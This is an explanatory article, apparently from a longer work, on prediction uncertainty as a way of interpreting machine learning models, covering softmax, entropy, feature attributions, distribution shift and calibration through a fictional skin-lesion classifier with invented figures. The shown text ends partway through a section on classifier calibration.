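# Prediction uncertainty as a way of interpreting machine learning models

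## What it means for a prediction to be uncertain

Prediction uncertainty is the degree to which a model's output for a particular input might be wrong. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introduction to the subject for neural networks, defines uncertainty more loosely, as lack of knowledge, imperfect information or the possibility of an error. It adds that a good measure should be low when the model is certain and highest when the model is only guessing. Uncertainty estimates are one way of interpreting a model because they give users some idea of how far to rely on an output, though they do not show how the model arrived at it. They are most useful with a black-box model, whose inputs and outputs are visible but whose internal computation is hidden or too complex to follow.

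A fictional model, with invented figures, sorts skin lesions into three diagnoses: benign mole, melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer) and psoriasis (a chronic inflammatory disease). For each lesion, a nurse records the diameter in millimetres, the irregularity of the border on a scale from 0 to 10, and the patient's age. These inputs are called features. A developer collects past lesions with confirmed diagnoses, called the training data, and runs an algorithm that adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs match those diagnoses as closely as possible. The trained model then takes the three features for a new patient and returns a diagnosis.

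### One label, two predictions

Patients A and B both get the label "benign mole". For patient A, the model gives probabilities of 0.96 for a mole, 0.03 for melanoma and 0.01 for psoriasis. For patient B, they are 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. The list of probabilities for every possible outcome is called the predictive distribution for that input. A doctor who saw only the labels might tell both patients the same thing and send them home. But for patient B, a mole is only five percentage points more likely than melanoma according to the model, and there is a 60% chance that the lesion is not a mole. *Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency* (Bhatt, Antorán and colleagues, 2021) draws the same contrast between two hypothetical patients who both get the result "no cancer".

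Statisticians interpret a probability, such as a 0.35 chance that a patient has melanoma, in two ways. Bayesians treat it as a degree of belief, while frequentists treat it as how often melanoma would turn up if the observation were repeated many times. Bhatt and colleagues say that the two kinds of estimate convey similar information in practice and that users can almost always treat them interchangeably.

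On either reading, a single outcome cannot prove the probability wrong. If patient B turns out to have psoriasis, the predicted label was wrong, but the 0.25 probability of psoriasis may have been right, since one in four such patients should have it. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) makes this point with a telehealth doctor who concludes from a photograph that melanoma is the most likely diagnosis, when the patient has psoriasis. If melanoma is the most common diagnosis among patients with those visible signs, the doctor's belief was rational given the available information.

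### Where the probabilities come from

Most neural network classifiers produce their probabilities with a function called softmax. The last layer of the network computes one raw score per label, which can be any number, positive or negative. Softmax takes the exponential of each raw score z and divides it by the sum of all the exponentials. For three diagnoses:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + exp(z₃))

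Raw scores of 4.56, 1.10 and 0 have exponentials of about 95.6, 3.0 and 1.0. Dividing each exponential by their sum, 99.6, gives patient A's probabilities of 0.96, 0.03 and 0.01.

The results lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1, so they look like probabilities. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) notes that such scores satisfy the basic axioms of probability but are not guaranteed to be calibrated, meaning that they may not match how often the predicted events happen. Nothing in the softmax formula ensures that, of 100 patients with A's scores, 96 have moles. Hullman and colleagues go further, calling softmax values "pseudoprobabilities" and denying that these values obey the laws of probability in general. That seems too strong for one patient and three mutually exclusive diagnoses, since a doctor can add 0.35 and 0.25 to get a figure for "melanoma or psoriasis".

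*Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2024) gives two reasons to distrust the scores. First, models are trained to give accurate outputs rather than accurate percentages, so a prediction scored 99.9% is not necessarily more likely to be correct than one scored 95%. Rudner and Toner concede in a note that the usual training objective does discourage confident mistakes to some extent. Second, the scores must sum to 100% across the available labels, so the model cannot answer "none of the above". Given the measurements of a wart, the skin-lesion model still divides the full 100% among mole, melanoma and psoriasis.

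Another weakness of the softmax formula is that it keeps the gaps between raw scores but discards their overall level, which can carry information about how familiar the input is. Adding the same amount to every score leaves the output unchanged, so scores of 14.56, 11.10 and 10 also yield patient A's distribution. Akhavan Attar, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)*, give an example from CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures in 100 categories. Two pictures got top softmax scores of 1.0 and 0.998. The network classified the first correctly, but ranked the correct category 27th for the second. The logarithm of the summed exponentials, which does depend on the overall level, was 32.49 for the easy picture and 14.08 for the hard one. This pair was chosen to make the point, but across the whole test set the same quantity tended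 to fall as pictures got harder.

### Summaries of a distribution

A list of three probabilities is easy to read. But the dermatology model tested in *Closing the AI generalisation gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences* (Rikhye, Loh and colleagues, 2025) gives a distribution over 419 skin conditions, and few doctors would want to see all of it. *probly* (2026), a paper on uncertainty-aware machine learning, distinguishes between representing uncertainty, such as with a full distribution, and quantifying it, which reduces the distribution to a number.

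The simplest measure of uncertainty is the top-label probability, which is 0.96 for patient A and 0.40 for patient B. It ignores how the remaining probability is divided among the other labels. Distributions of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01 and of 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25 have the same top-label probability, but only two diagnoses are plausible in the first, while all three are in the second.

Entropy takes the whole distribution into account. It is zero when all the probability sits on one outcome and largest when the probability is spread evenly. To compute it, multiply each probability by its natural logarithm, add up the products and reverse the sign:

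H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + p₃ ln p₃)

For patient A, the three terms are 0.039, 0.105 and 0.046, which add up to about 0.19. For patient B, they are 0.367, 0.367 and 0.347, which add up to about 1.08. These totals are in nats, the unit for natural logarithms; logarithms to base 2 would give bits. The maximum entropy for K labels is ln K, which is about 1.10 for three diagnoses, so patient B's distribution is close to even. Entropies are comparable only between problems with the same number of labels. With 419 conditions, the maximum is about 6.04, and an entropy of 1.08 would indicate a fairly confident prediction.

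Entropy does not show which outcome is likely. Swapping the probabilities of mole and melanoma in patient A's distribution leaves the entropy at 0.19, even though the patient now almost certainly has cancer. Bhatt and colleagues consider this useful when a system refers uncertain cases to a doctor, because the decision to refer may depend only on how uncertain the system is. But entropy does not distinguish uncertainty between mole and psoriasis from uncertainty between mole and melanoma, a difference that matters greatly to the patient.

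When the outcome is a number, the usual summary of uncertainty is the variance, the average squared distance from the mean, or its square root, the standard deviation. A prediction interval gives a range, for example from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of the predictive distribution, which holds 95% of the probability. Bhatt and colleagues' example is a forecast of 943 crimes in a city, plus or minus 10. They call the range a confidence interval, a term many statisticians reserve for ranges around an unknown parameter. For yes-or-no questions, the variance is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of "yes", and cannot exceed 0.25. For "melanoma or not", it is about 0.03 for patient A and 0.23 for patient B.

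A prediction set is the equivalent of an interval for predictions that are labels rather than numbers. One way to build it is to add diagnoses in order of probability until their total reaches 90%. Patient A's set then contains only "mole". Patient B's contains all three diagnoses, because mole and melanoma together reach just 75%. *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI* (2025) explains that this method would yield the smallest set that reaches the target if the probabilities were the true ones. Inputs with higher entropy would then tend to get larger sets. A model's own scores may not match the true probabilities, so its sets may not contain the true diagnosis 90% of the time. Conformal prediction corrects this by guaranteeing how often, on average, the sets contain the true outcome. The model in Rikhye and colleagues' study used a related rule, adding scores from the highest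 down until the total passed a threshold, so it listed more conditions when its prediction was less certain.

### Average accuracy and the single case

Suppose the skin-lesion model is right for 93 patients in 100. That figure measures the model's accuracy over a whole population. It is the same for patients A and B, so a doctor cannot use it to decide which of the two labels to doubt.

An average error rate can hide large differences between predictions. In *Uncertainty Identifies Difficult Samples Across Methods*, Koole, Guo and Valdenegro-Toro (2026) trained networks on skin-lesion images from 18 sources and tested them on 5,920 other images. Their best-calibrated method, which averages the predictions of five separately trained networks, misjudged whether the lesion was malignant in 7.4% of the images. When they set aside the fifth of the images with the highest entropy, the error rate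 on the rest fell to 2.5%. The uncertain fifth therefore held nearly three quarters of the mistakes, and more than a quarter of the predictions in it were wrong.

Low entropy did not guarantee a correct classification, however. Koole and colleagues also graded each image by how many of the other methods misclassified it. Entropy rose with this measure of difficulty but dipped for the images that all the other methods got wrong, and overconfidence peaked on those same images. High entropy picks out lesions that are ambiguous to the networks. A malignant lesion that looks clearly benign gives a sharp distribution around the wrong answer, and no summary of that distribution can reveal the mistake.

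A model with higher average accuracy does not necessarily give more reliable confidence figures. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared several designs of image classifier on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. ConvNeXt was 86.2% accurate, and its confidence differed from its observed accuracy by 9.4 percentage points on average. The older Vision Transformer was 81.8% accurate, but its average gap was only 3.8 points. The newer designs were mostly underconfident, whereas earlier research had reported overconfidence.

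### When the cases change

Accuracy and confidence figures hold for cases similar to the ones that produced them. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. If a general practice adopts the skin-lesion model after developers trained it on a cancer clinic's records, many of the practice's patients will have eczema or fungal infections, which were absent from the training data.

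Kunwor, Poudel and colleagues tested a shift of this sort in *Disease Burden over Skin Tone* (2026). They took a network trained on skin-cancer images, kept its internal representation of each image fixed, and fitted a simple new classifier on top for each task. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for each class, was 0.62 on familiar cancer images and 0.21 on seven groups of mostly non-cancerous conditions, where random guessing would score about 0.14. The comparison is rough because the two tasks have different classes. But missing labels can't explain the low score, because the new classifier was trained on the new labels. A network trained on everyday photographs also scored higher on the same conditions, at 0.31.

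*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that confidence can rise as accuracy falls in ReLU networks, a very common family. These networks divide the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions and compute the raw scores in each region by a linear formula. If all of a patient's measurements are multiplied by a larger and larger factor, the input ends up in a region that stretches to infinity. There each label's score changes at its own constant rate, so the gap between the highest score and the rest grows without limit and the top softmax value approaches 1. This holds for almost every starting point, provided that no two labels share the same linear part.

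The proof requires inputs with no upper bound, so it does not apply directly to images, whose pixel values have a fixed range. Recorded measurements have no fixed maximum, and a diameter entered in the wrong unit can be far outside the range of the training data. The theorem does not specify how far from the training data an input must be before problems start.

### What access to the model allows

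Which estimates an outsider can compute depends on how much of the model is open to them.

| Access | What it yields for patient B | Methods it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Final label only | "Benign mole" | Comparison with similar cases; a second model that estimates when the first is wrong |
| Scores | 0.40, 0.35, 0.25 | Top-label probability, entropy, recalibration, prediction sets |
| Repeated sampling | Many answers to one query, if the answers vary | Answer frequencies and their entropy |
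| Weights | Raw scores and internal activity | Measures built on raw scores; random perturbation of the network |
| Freedom to retrain | New versions of the model | Ensembles, Bayesian training, changes to the training objective |

Papers define "black box" differently. *Active Bayesian Assessment for Black-Box Classifiers* (2020) uses the term for a model whose class scores are visible. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026), a survey of language models, reserves it for models that return only their answers, and *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) calls a model that also exposes some probabilities a grey box. The difference matters in practice because many commercial interfaces to language models withhold the probabilities, as *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models* (2025) points out.

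Uncertainty can be estimated even when a model outputs only a label. *Ensembling Uncertainty Measures to Improve Safety of Black-Box Classifiers* (2023) lists measures that don't need scores. One checks whether the classifier gives the same label to the most similar known cases. Another uses a separate network instead of the classifier. The network is trained to compress and restore typical inputs, and a badly restored input is treated as unfamiliar. *Large Language Model Confidence Estimation via Black-Box Access* (2024) describes an auxiliary model that learns only from a language model's prompts and answers to estimate how likely an answer is to be correct.

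Repeated sampling helps only if the output varies. The skin-lesion model always returns the same result for the same measurements, but a language model usually draws its answers at random. If a language model answered "mole" in 40 of 100 draws, "melanoma" in 35 and "psoriasis" in 25, those frequencies could replace patient B's hidden scores. *Conformal Sets in Multiple-Choice Question Answering under Black-Box Settings* (2025) tested this substitution on language models and found it workable for telling right answers from wrong ones. One can also ask a language model to state its confidence in words or numbers, which *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) treats as a separate family of methods.

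An analyst who has the model's weights can switch off random parts of the network on each of several passes and measure how much the output changes. Koole and colleagues compared this method with others. Retraining the model gives the analyst the most options but takes the most computation. An ensemble of five networks requires training five times, which is practical for a model with three features but seldom for a large language model.

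## How uncertainty estimates differ from feature-level explanations

Feature attribution, the most common way to explain a single prediction, gives each input feature a number for its contribution. For a skin lesion, the numbers might show that an irregular border raised the score for melanoma and that the patient's youth lowered it. These numbers can change while the prediction's uncertainty estimate stays the same, and vice versa.

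### Dividing a prediction among its features

To keep the arithmetic short, suppose that a simpler version of the skin-lesion model only separates melanoma from everything else. It computes one score from the three features, with invented weights:

score = −6.8 + 0.2 × diameter + 0.6 × border irregularity + 0.04 × age

The probability of melanoma is 1 / (1 + exp(−score)), which is the form softmax takes with two labels. The average patient has a 5 mm lesion, a border irregularity of 3 and an age of 50. That gives a score of −2.0 and a probability of 0.12. Patient B has a 9 mm lesion, a border irregularity of 5 and an age of 35, so the score is −0.6 and the probability is 0.35, as in the three-label model.

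Patient B's score is 1.4 higher than the average patient's, and an attribution method divides this difference among the three features. One popular rule is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for sharing the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, compare it to paying the employees of a company. Each employee receives the average increase in profit from joining a group of colleagues, taken over every group they could join. For feature i out of d features:

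φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every group S of features that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of features in S. v(S) is the model's output when the features in S have the patient's values and the rest have average values, so the second bracket is the change in output from adding feature i to S. The first bracket is a weight equal to the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly the members of S come before i.

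With three features, border irregularity can join four groups.

| Features already at patient B's values | Weight | Score before adding border | Score after | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | −2.0 | −0.8 | 1.2 |
| Diameter | 1/6 | −1.2 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| Age | 1/6 | −2.6 | −1.4 | 1.2 |
| Diameter and age | 1/3 | −1.8 | −0.6 | 1.2 |

The weighted average is 1.2. All four differences are equal because the score is a plain sum, so the attribution is the feature's weight times the distance of its value from the feature's average, 0.6 × (5 − 3). *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), which introduced the SHAP family of methods, gives this shortcut for linear models with independent features. By the same rule, diameter contributes 0.2 × (9 − 5) = 0.8 and age contributes 0.04 × (35 − 50) = −0.6.

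The three attributions add up to 1.4, the whole gap between patient B's prediction and the mean prediction. *Interprétabilité des modèles* (2020), a French review of explanation methods, derives the general result that a linear model's contributions sum to the prediction minus the mean prediction. Lundberg and Lee's printed formula starts from the model's constant term (here −6.8) instead of the mean prediction, which would give the wrong total.

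When the output is a probability, a feature's effect depends on the order in which features are added. If border irregularity is added first, it raises patient B's probability of melanoma from 0.12 to 0.31. If it is added after diameter, it raises the probability from 0.23 to 0.50. Averaged over all orders, border irregularity contributes 0.20, diameter 0.13 and age −0.10. Adding these to the average patient's 0.12 gives patient B's predicted probability of 0.35.

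*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) explains that many researchers favour this rule because it is the only one that always distributes the exact total, treats interchangeable features equally, gives nothing to a feature that never changes the output, and adds up properly when two games are combined. But the proof assumes a definition of an absent feature, and the choice of definition can change the attributions. Chen and colleagues show this with a linear model that uses a person's height, weight and gender. If absent features are set to zero, a man's gender gets an attribution of 0 when men are coded as 0, but −10 when men are coded as 1 in an otherwise equivalent model. Using averages for absent features removes the discrepancy in this case, though the average gender code doesn't correspond to any real person.

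### Two models with the same weights

Suppose one developer fits the melanoma score to 50 patient records, another fits it to 50,000, and both happen to arrive at exactly the weights above. If they also use the same average patient as the baseline, they will get identical attributions for every patient, because the Shapley formula uses only the baseline and the model's outputs. Sarpong and Commey list this property, called implementation invariance, among the conditions researchers use to compare attribution methods. The requirement is sensible, since an explanation should not depend on how someone wrote the code, but it also means that the explanation does not show how much data the model was trained on.

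The first developer has far less reason to trust the weights. The standard error of a weight is roughly how much it would vary from one random sample of patients to another, and it shrinks with the square root of the number of records. If the border weight has a standard error of 0.01 with 50,000 records, it would have one of about 0.32 with 50. Patient B's border is two points more irregular than average, so a 95% range for its contribution would run from 1.16 to 1.24 in the large sample and from about 0 to 2.4 in the small one. Because the second range reaches about zero, the first developer can't rule out that irregular borders have nothing to do with melanoma.

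The predicted probability and its entropy do not reveal this difference either, because both models give patient B a 0.35 chance of melanoma. An uncertainty estimate can separate the models only if it uses something beyond their finished weights, such as how much the weights would have changed with other training data. The example therefore distinguishes attributions from epistemic uncertainty, which is uncertainty attributed to the model's lack of knowledge of how inputs relate to outcomes. It does not show that a single model's probabilities are more informative about the training data than its attributions are.

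### Two patients with the same probability

Patient C also has a 9 mm lesion, but with a border irregularity of 2 and an age of 80. The score is again −0.6, so patients B and C have the same 0.35 probability of melanoma and the same entropy, 0.65 out of a possible 0.69. Their attributions for two of the three features are reversed:

| | Diameter | Border irregularity | Age | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
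| Patient B | 0.8 | 1.2 | −0.6 | 1.4 |
| Patient C | 0.8 | −0.6 | 1.2 | 1.4 |

A doctor who saw only the probability or the entropy could not tell these cases apart. A doctor who also saw the attributions might re-examine the border of patient B's lesion, where an error by the nurse would matter most. Patient C's lesion has a smoother border than average, and the score is high mainly because of the patient's age.

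A doctor who knows the baseline can recover the model's probability of melanoma from the attributions, because they sum to the score minus the baseline. Adding the three attributions to the baseline of −2.0 gives the score of −0.6, which corresponds to a probability of 0.35. The doctor could do the same with three diagnoses, but would need a set of attributions for each. The attributions do not show whether 35 in 100 patients with this score have melanoma.

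### Uncertainty as a form of transparency

Bhatt and colleagues argue from this gap to a broader view of what makes an AI system transparent. Their argument can be set out in four premises:

1. Algorithmic transparency means exposing information about a model's behaviour to people so that they can understand, improve and contest its predictions.
2. Research on transparency has mostly concentrated on explainability, which aims to provide reasons for a model's behaviour.
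3. Reasons alone may not be enough for people to judge whether the model is wrong or lacks the knowledge to do the task.
4. Uncertainty estimates can help people to judge this if they are well calibrated and well communicated.

Bhatt and colleagues conclude that estimating and communicating uncertainty is a form of transparency that complements explanation. The models built from 50 and 50,000 records support their central claim that explanations alone are not enough. In one passage they call uncertainty an "alternative" form of transparency, but "complementary", the word in their abstract, is more accurate. For patients B and C, replacing the attributions with a probability would lose information that the doctor needs.

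Breast cancer is more common in older women, so a model's training data may include few young patients, and its error rate for them may be higher. A developer who sees high epistemic uncertainty for young patients can collect more data on them. A feature attribution for a young patient's prediction might look sensible without revealing the shortage of data.

An uncertainty score does not show why a model made a prediction. This matters most when a confident model relies on an irrelevant feature. *Explainability and uncertainty* (Salvi, Seoni and colleagues, 2025) describes Stanford research on an algorithm that was more likely to classify skin lesions as malignant when the picture included a ruler, because rulers were more common in the training pictures of malignant lesions. Such a model could be both confident and correct on test pictures from the same source, so neither its entropy nor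 its calibration would look suspicious. An attribution that highlighted the ruler could expose the fault. This is a good reason to keep feature-level explanations, though uncertainty estimates can still complement them. Researchers can also apply attribution methods to the uncertainty itself, as *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* (2026) does, to find which features made a model uncertain.

A more serious difficulty is that a miscalibrated score misleads people. If only 5 in 100 patients with a stated probability of 0.35 have melanoma, anyone who takes that number literally would be better off without it. Bhatt and colleagues accept this, writing that a model with poorly calibrated uncertainty "cannot be transparent" because its estimates provide false information. Their conclusion therefore covers only models whose calibration someone has checked, and many models in use would not qualify.

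Attributions can also mislead, and their errors are harder to detect. A developer can compare stated probabilities with past patients' outcomes, but there is no outcome to check a feature's Shapley value against. Sarpong and Commey argue that when two attribution methods disagree, it usually makes no sense to ask which is correct, because they rest on different assumptions. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the methods often ranked the features quite differently for the same prediction, with a median rank correlation below 0.5 (1 would be perfect agreement).

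Checking uncertainty estimates against outcomes has limits too, especially under distribution shift. *Robustness and uncertainty* (2025) contrasts these estimates with a measure of how much uncertainty a model could tolerate before its prediction changed. In an earlier comparison by the same researchers, this robustness measure better identified reliable predictions, at least on artificial data under distribution shift or with little data. Users particularly need a warning in those situations.

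The objection about contesting a decision is stronger. Lipton, in Communications of the ACM, points out that someone who knows the reasons for a decision can challenge a flawed premise and hope to overturn the decision. Suppose a clerk typed patient C's age as 80 when it is really 50. The attribution of 1.2 for age draws attention to the error, which the probability of melanoma alone would not do, and correcting the age lowers that probability from 0.35 to 0.14.

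A patient with only the probability could still challenge how the clinic used the prediction. If a clinic sent patient B home with the label "benign mole", the 0.35 would be good grounds for demanding a biopsy. Wide uncertainty due to a lack of similar cases would be grounds for asking a human to decide. An attribution also helps people challenge how the model reached the prediction. Bhatt and colleagues name contesting predictions as one of the purposes of transparency, and uncertainty estimates serve that purpose only in part.

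### Uncertainty and incomplete problems

In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) argue that people need interpretability when the formal statement of a problem is incomplete, which suggests why the objections succeed in some cases and not others. For example, a lender may want fair decisions but be unable to list every kind of unfairness in advance. A clinical system may be optimised to control cholesterol without accounting for whether patients will stick to the treatment. In such cases, an explanation can reveal something the designers left out.

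Doshi-Velez and Kim distinguish this incompleteness from uncertainty, which engineers can quantify and reason about formally. Their examples of uncertainty are an imprecise estimate of a missile's position and the effect of learning from a small data set, which is a variance that one can calculate. Incompleteness instead produces a bias of unknown size.

On this account, uncertainty estimates address the problem with the 50-record model, while explanations address the problem with the ruler. The melanoma score can assign a probability to each outcome its designers considered, but not to the possibility that they set it the wrong task. Even a perfect explanation of how the score works would not make 50 records enough data.

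It is less clear whether Doshi-Velez and Kim would count an uncertainty estimate as a way of interpreting a model. They define interpretability as the ability to explain or present something in understandable terms to a human. Most people can understand "About 35 in 100 patients like this have melanoma", so it arguably fits the definition. But it does little to meet the need they think interpretability serves. They also accept that some systems need no explanation, either because mistakes have no serious consequences or because people have come to trust the system through long use in real applications. In the second case, evidence of reliability takes the place of an explanation, which is close to what Bhatt and colleagues want from uncertainty estimates.

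The boundary between the two categories is also less sharp than the missile example suggests. To calculate the variance due to a small data set, a developer has to assume something about the form of the true relationship. The range of 0 to 2.4 for patient B's border assumes that the score is a weighted sum. If melanoma risk rises steeply above a certain diameter, the range is wrong by an unknown amount, because the gap in how the developer set up the problem also affects the uncertainty estimate.

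### Are uncertainty and interpretability one idea?

In *All You Need for Counterfactual Explainability*, Sokol and Hüllermeier (2025) start from this dependence on assumptions and make the stronger claim that uncertainty quantification and built-in interpretability are "different views of the same underlying idea". By built-in (or "ante-hoc") interpretability they mean restricting a model to a form that people can inspect, such as a short decision tree or a weighted sum, whereas "post-hoc" methods explain a model from the outside after training.

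An uncertainty estimate depends on which kinds of model the developer was willing to consider. For example, a new point may lie far from any training data. If only straight boundaries between two classes are allowed, all the plausible boundaries put the point on the same side, and its classification seems fairly certain. If curved boundaries are allowed too, some plausible ones put it on the other side, and its classification becomes uncertain, even though the data are the same. Decision trees have a similar weakness. A tree divides the space of inputs into boxes, some of which extend forever in one direction. Closing these boxes off on all sides can drastically change the predictions and uncertainty estimates for unusual inputs.

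From this, Sokol and Hüllermeier infer that an uncertainty estimate is trustworthy only when the model's assumptions are explicit, as they are in an interpretable model. Estimates added from outside the model may conflict with how it works, just as post-hoc explanations may misrepresent it. *Uncertainty Quantification as a Principled Foundation for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Sokol, Thies and Hüllermeier, 2025), a longer version of the paper, repeats the claim with one part reversed. Read literally, the earlier version makes uncertainty quantification necessary for a strong notion of interpretability, while the later one makes interpretability necessary for a strong notion of uncertainty. The argument from model assumptions supports only the later wording.

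Even then, it shows only that one thing depends on the other, not that they are the same. The two melanoma scores show that they differ. Both are weighted sums with the same weights, so they are equally easy to inspect, but the uncertainty about those weights is about 32 times greater for one than for the other. Being able to inspect a model makes it easier to see what an uncertainty estimate assumes, but does not provide the estimate. The experiments in the longer paper do not settle the matter either. They concern counterfactual explanations, which give a small change to the input that would have changed the model's output, and they estimate uncertainty with ensembles of models, a method the paper describes as unintelligible to humans.

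Sokol and Hüllermeier discuss several reasons why others might reject their position:

- Reliable uncertainty estimates are hard to get and sometimes impossible, so making explanation research depend on them could slow it down.
- Explanations might themselves become probabilistic, which would make them harder for lay people to follow. The longer paper suggests interfaces that show the complicated parts only on request.
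- When little is at stake, an interpretable model that outputs plain labels may be good enough. They reply that merely considering uncertainty can still be instructive.
- Causal models might be a better foundation for explanations, though they think that building such models is often unrealistic.

They also concede that their approach is "inapplicable" to black boxes, for which outside uncertainty estimates and post-hoc explanations are largely unavoidable. The longer paper softens this, reporting that its techniques remain competitive even with stand-in estimates. The original concession matters more for a doctor using a commercial model whose workings are secret. If a model's assumptions are hidden, the only way to judge its uncertainty estimates is to compare them with outcomes.

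### Uncertainty within explanations

Researchers increasingly combine uncertainty estimates with feature-level explanations. *Concerning Uncertainty* (Löfström, Löfström and colleagues, 2026) surveys 46 papers that build uncertainty into explanations, excluding those that merely report it next to a prediction, and identifies three roles for it. Some methods treat uncertainty as part of the explanation, for example by giving patient B's probability as a range. Others use it to limit or adjust an explanation that a standard method has produced. *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition* (Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) does this by rejecting explanations of predictions with high epistemic uncertainty. A third group uses uncertainty to test how stable an explanation is, for example by checking whether border irregularity would still get about 1.2 if the model were retrained.

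These categories are not yet settled. Löfström and colleagues give somewhat different lists elsewhere in the survey, one of which includes using uncertainty to improve the training data. They classed the type of uncertainty as unclear or unspecified in 10 of the 46 papers, but found that definitions became more precise from about 2023. They also found that most of the studies neglected how people perceive and use the explanations. The survey is therefore good evidence that the combination is technically possible, but weak evidence that it helps people make better decisions.

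Which information is useful depends on the reader's task. Bhatt and colleagues distinguish between doctors making a diagnosis, patients trying to understand one, and review boards examining decisions across many hospitals. Developers and auditors have different needs.

| Information | Question it helps to answer | Who needs it most | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | How often is the model right overall? | Review boards choosing or monitoring a model | It can hide high error rates for some groups of patients |
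| Feature attribution | Which measurements raised or lowered this score? | Patients contesting a result; developers looking for faults like the ruler | It changes with the baseline and method, and users may mistake it for a list of causes |
| Counterfactual explanation | What change to the input would have changed the result? | Patients who want to know what made the difference | The suggested change may be unrealistic |
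| Predicted probability or entropy | How likely is this prediction to be wrong? | Doctors deciding whether to order another test | It may be miscalibrated, and a confident model can be wrong |
| Epistemic uncertainty | How well do the training data support this prediction? | Developers deciding what data to collect; doctors with unusual patients | It depends on the assumed form of the model |
| A model with an inspectable form | How does the model turn any input into an output? | Auditors and technical experts | Clear weights can rest on very little data |

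## When a stated probability can be believed

A single outcome cannot prove a probability wrong, so a doctor checking a model's probabilities needs the confirmed diagnoses of many patients to whom the model gave similar probabilities.

### What calibration requires

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, call a classifier perfectly calibrated if

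P(Ŷ = Y | P̂ = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1

Here Ŷ is the predicted label, Y is the true label, and P̂ is the top-label probability, also called the model's confidence. In words, 80% of predictions with a confidence of 0.80 are correct, and accuracy matches confidence at every other level too.

This condition covers only the top label. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) contrasts it with a stricter one, under which every probability in the distribution must match how often its label is correct. Of every 100 patients given patient B's distribution of 0.40 for a mole, 0.35 for melanoma and 0.25 for psoriasis, 40 must have moles, 35 melanoma and 25 psoriasis. If 25 had melanoma and 35 had psoriasis, the model could still pass the top-label test, because 40 would have moles as predicted, but it would overstate these patients' risk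 of melanoma by ten percentage points. Both papers mainly report top-label figures, as much of the field does, so a doctor worried about melanoma would need a separate check of the melanoma probabilities.

### Measuring the gap

A reliability diagram shows calibration as a graph. To build one, a developer runs the model on patients who were not in the training data and sorts its predictions into bins by confidence, such as 0.5 to 0.6 and 0.6 to 0.7. For each bin, the developer plots the share of correct predictions against the average confidence. A perfectly calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. Points below it indicate overconfidence, and points above it underconfidence.

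Here is an invented test of the skin-lesion model on 100 patients:

| Confidence | Predictions | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 50 | 43 | 0.86 | 0.09 |
| 0.75 | 30 | 21 | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| 0.55 | 20 | 11 | 0.55 | 0.00 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number. It is the average gap, weighted by the share of predictions in each bin:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

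For this test, the expected calibration error is 0.5 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.00 = 0.06, so the stated confidence is off by six percentage points on average. Guo and colleagues also describe the maximum calibration error, which is the largest gap in any bin, here 0.09. This measure suits high-risk uses, where badly wrong probabilities in even one bin could do harm.

The choice of bins can change the ECE. Suppose that 0.95 was only the average confidence of the first 50 predictions. Half had a confidence of 0.91, and 24 of those 25 were correct. The other half had a confidence of 0.99, and only 19 of those 25 were correct. The total is still 43 correct, but the model was underconfident by 0.05 on the first half and overconfident by 0.23 on the second. These errors partly cancel out in a single bin. With a separate bin for each half, the ECE rises from 0.06 to 0.085, although the predictions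 are the same.

Narrow bins each contain few predictions, so their accuracy depends heavily on luck. Even with the three rows of the table, a perfectly calibrated model would get an ECE of about 0.05 on average from 100 patients, so a result of 0.06 is weak evidence of miscalibration. The first row is stronger evidence, because a calibrated model would make seven or more mistakes in 50 predictions at 0.95 only about 1% of the time.

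Researchers also bin predictions differently when they calculate ECE. Guo and colleagues used 15 bins of equal width, Hekler and colleagues used 15 bins with equal numbers of predictions, and Minderer and colleagues used 100 such bins. ECE values are therefore safer to compare within a study than between studies.

### Telling right predictions from wrong ones

A model can be perfectly calibrated and still be useless. Suppose 15% of a clinic's patients have melanoma (the base rate), and a model gives every patient a 0.15 probability of melanoma. The stated probability matches the observed frequency, so the calibration error is zero. But the model does not distinguish between patients, so it doesn't help the doctor decide which of them to refer.

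In *Classifier Calibration at Scale*, Manokhin and Grønhaug (2026) tested 21 classifiers on yes-or-no predictions from tables of real data. One was a dummy that always predicted the base rate, and it had the best average rank on a measure closely related to the expected calibration error (ECE).

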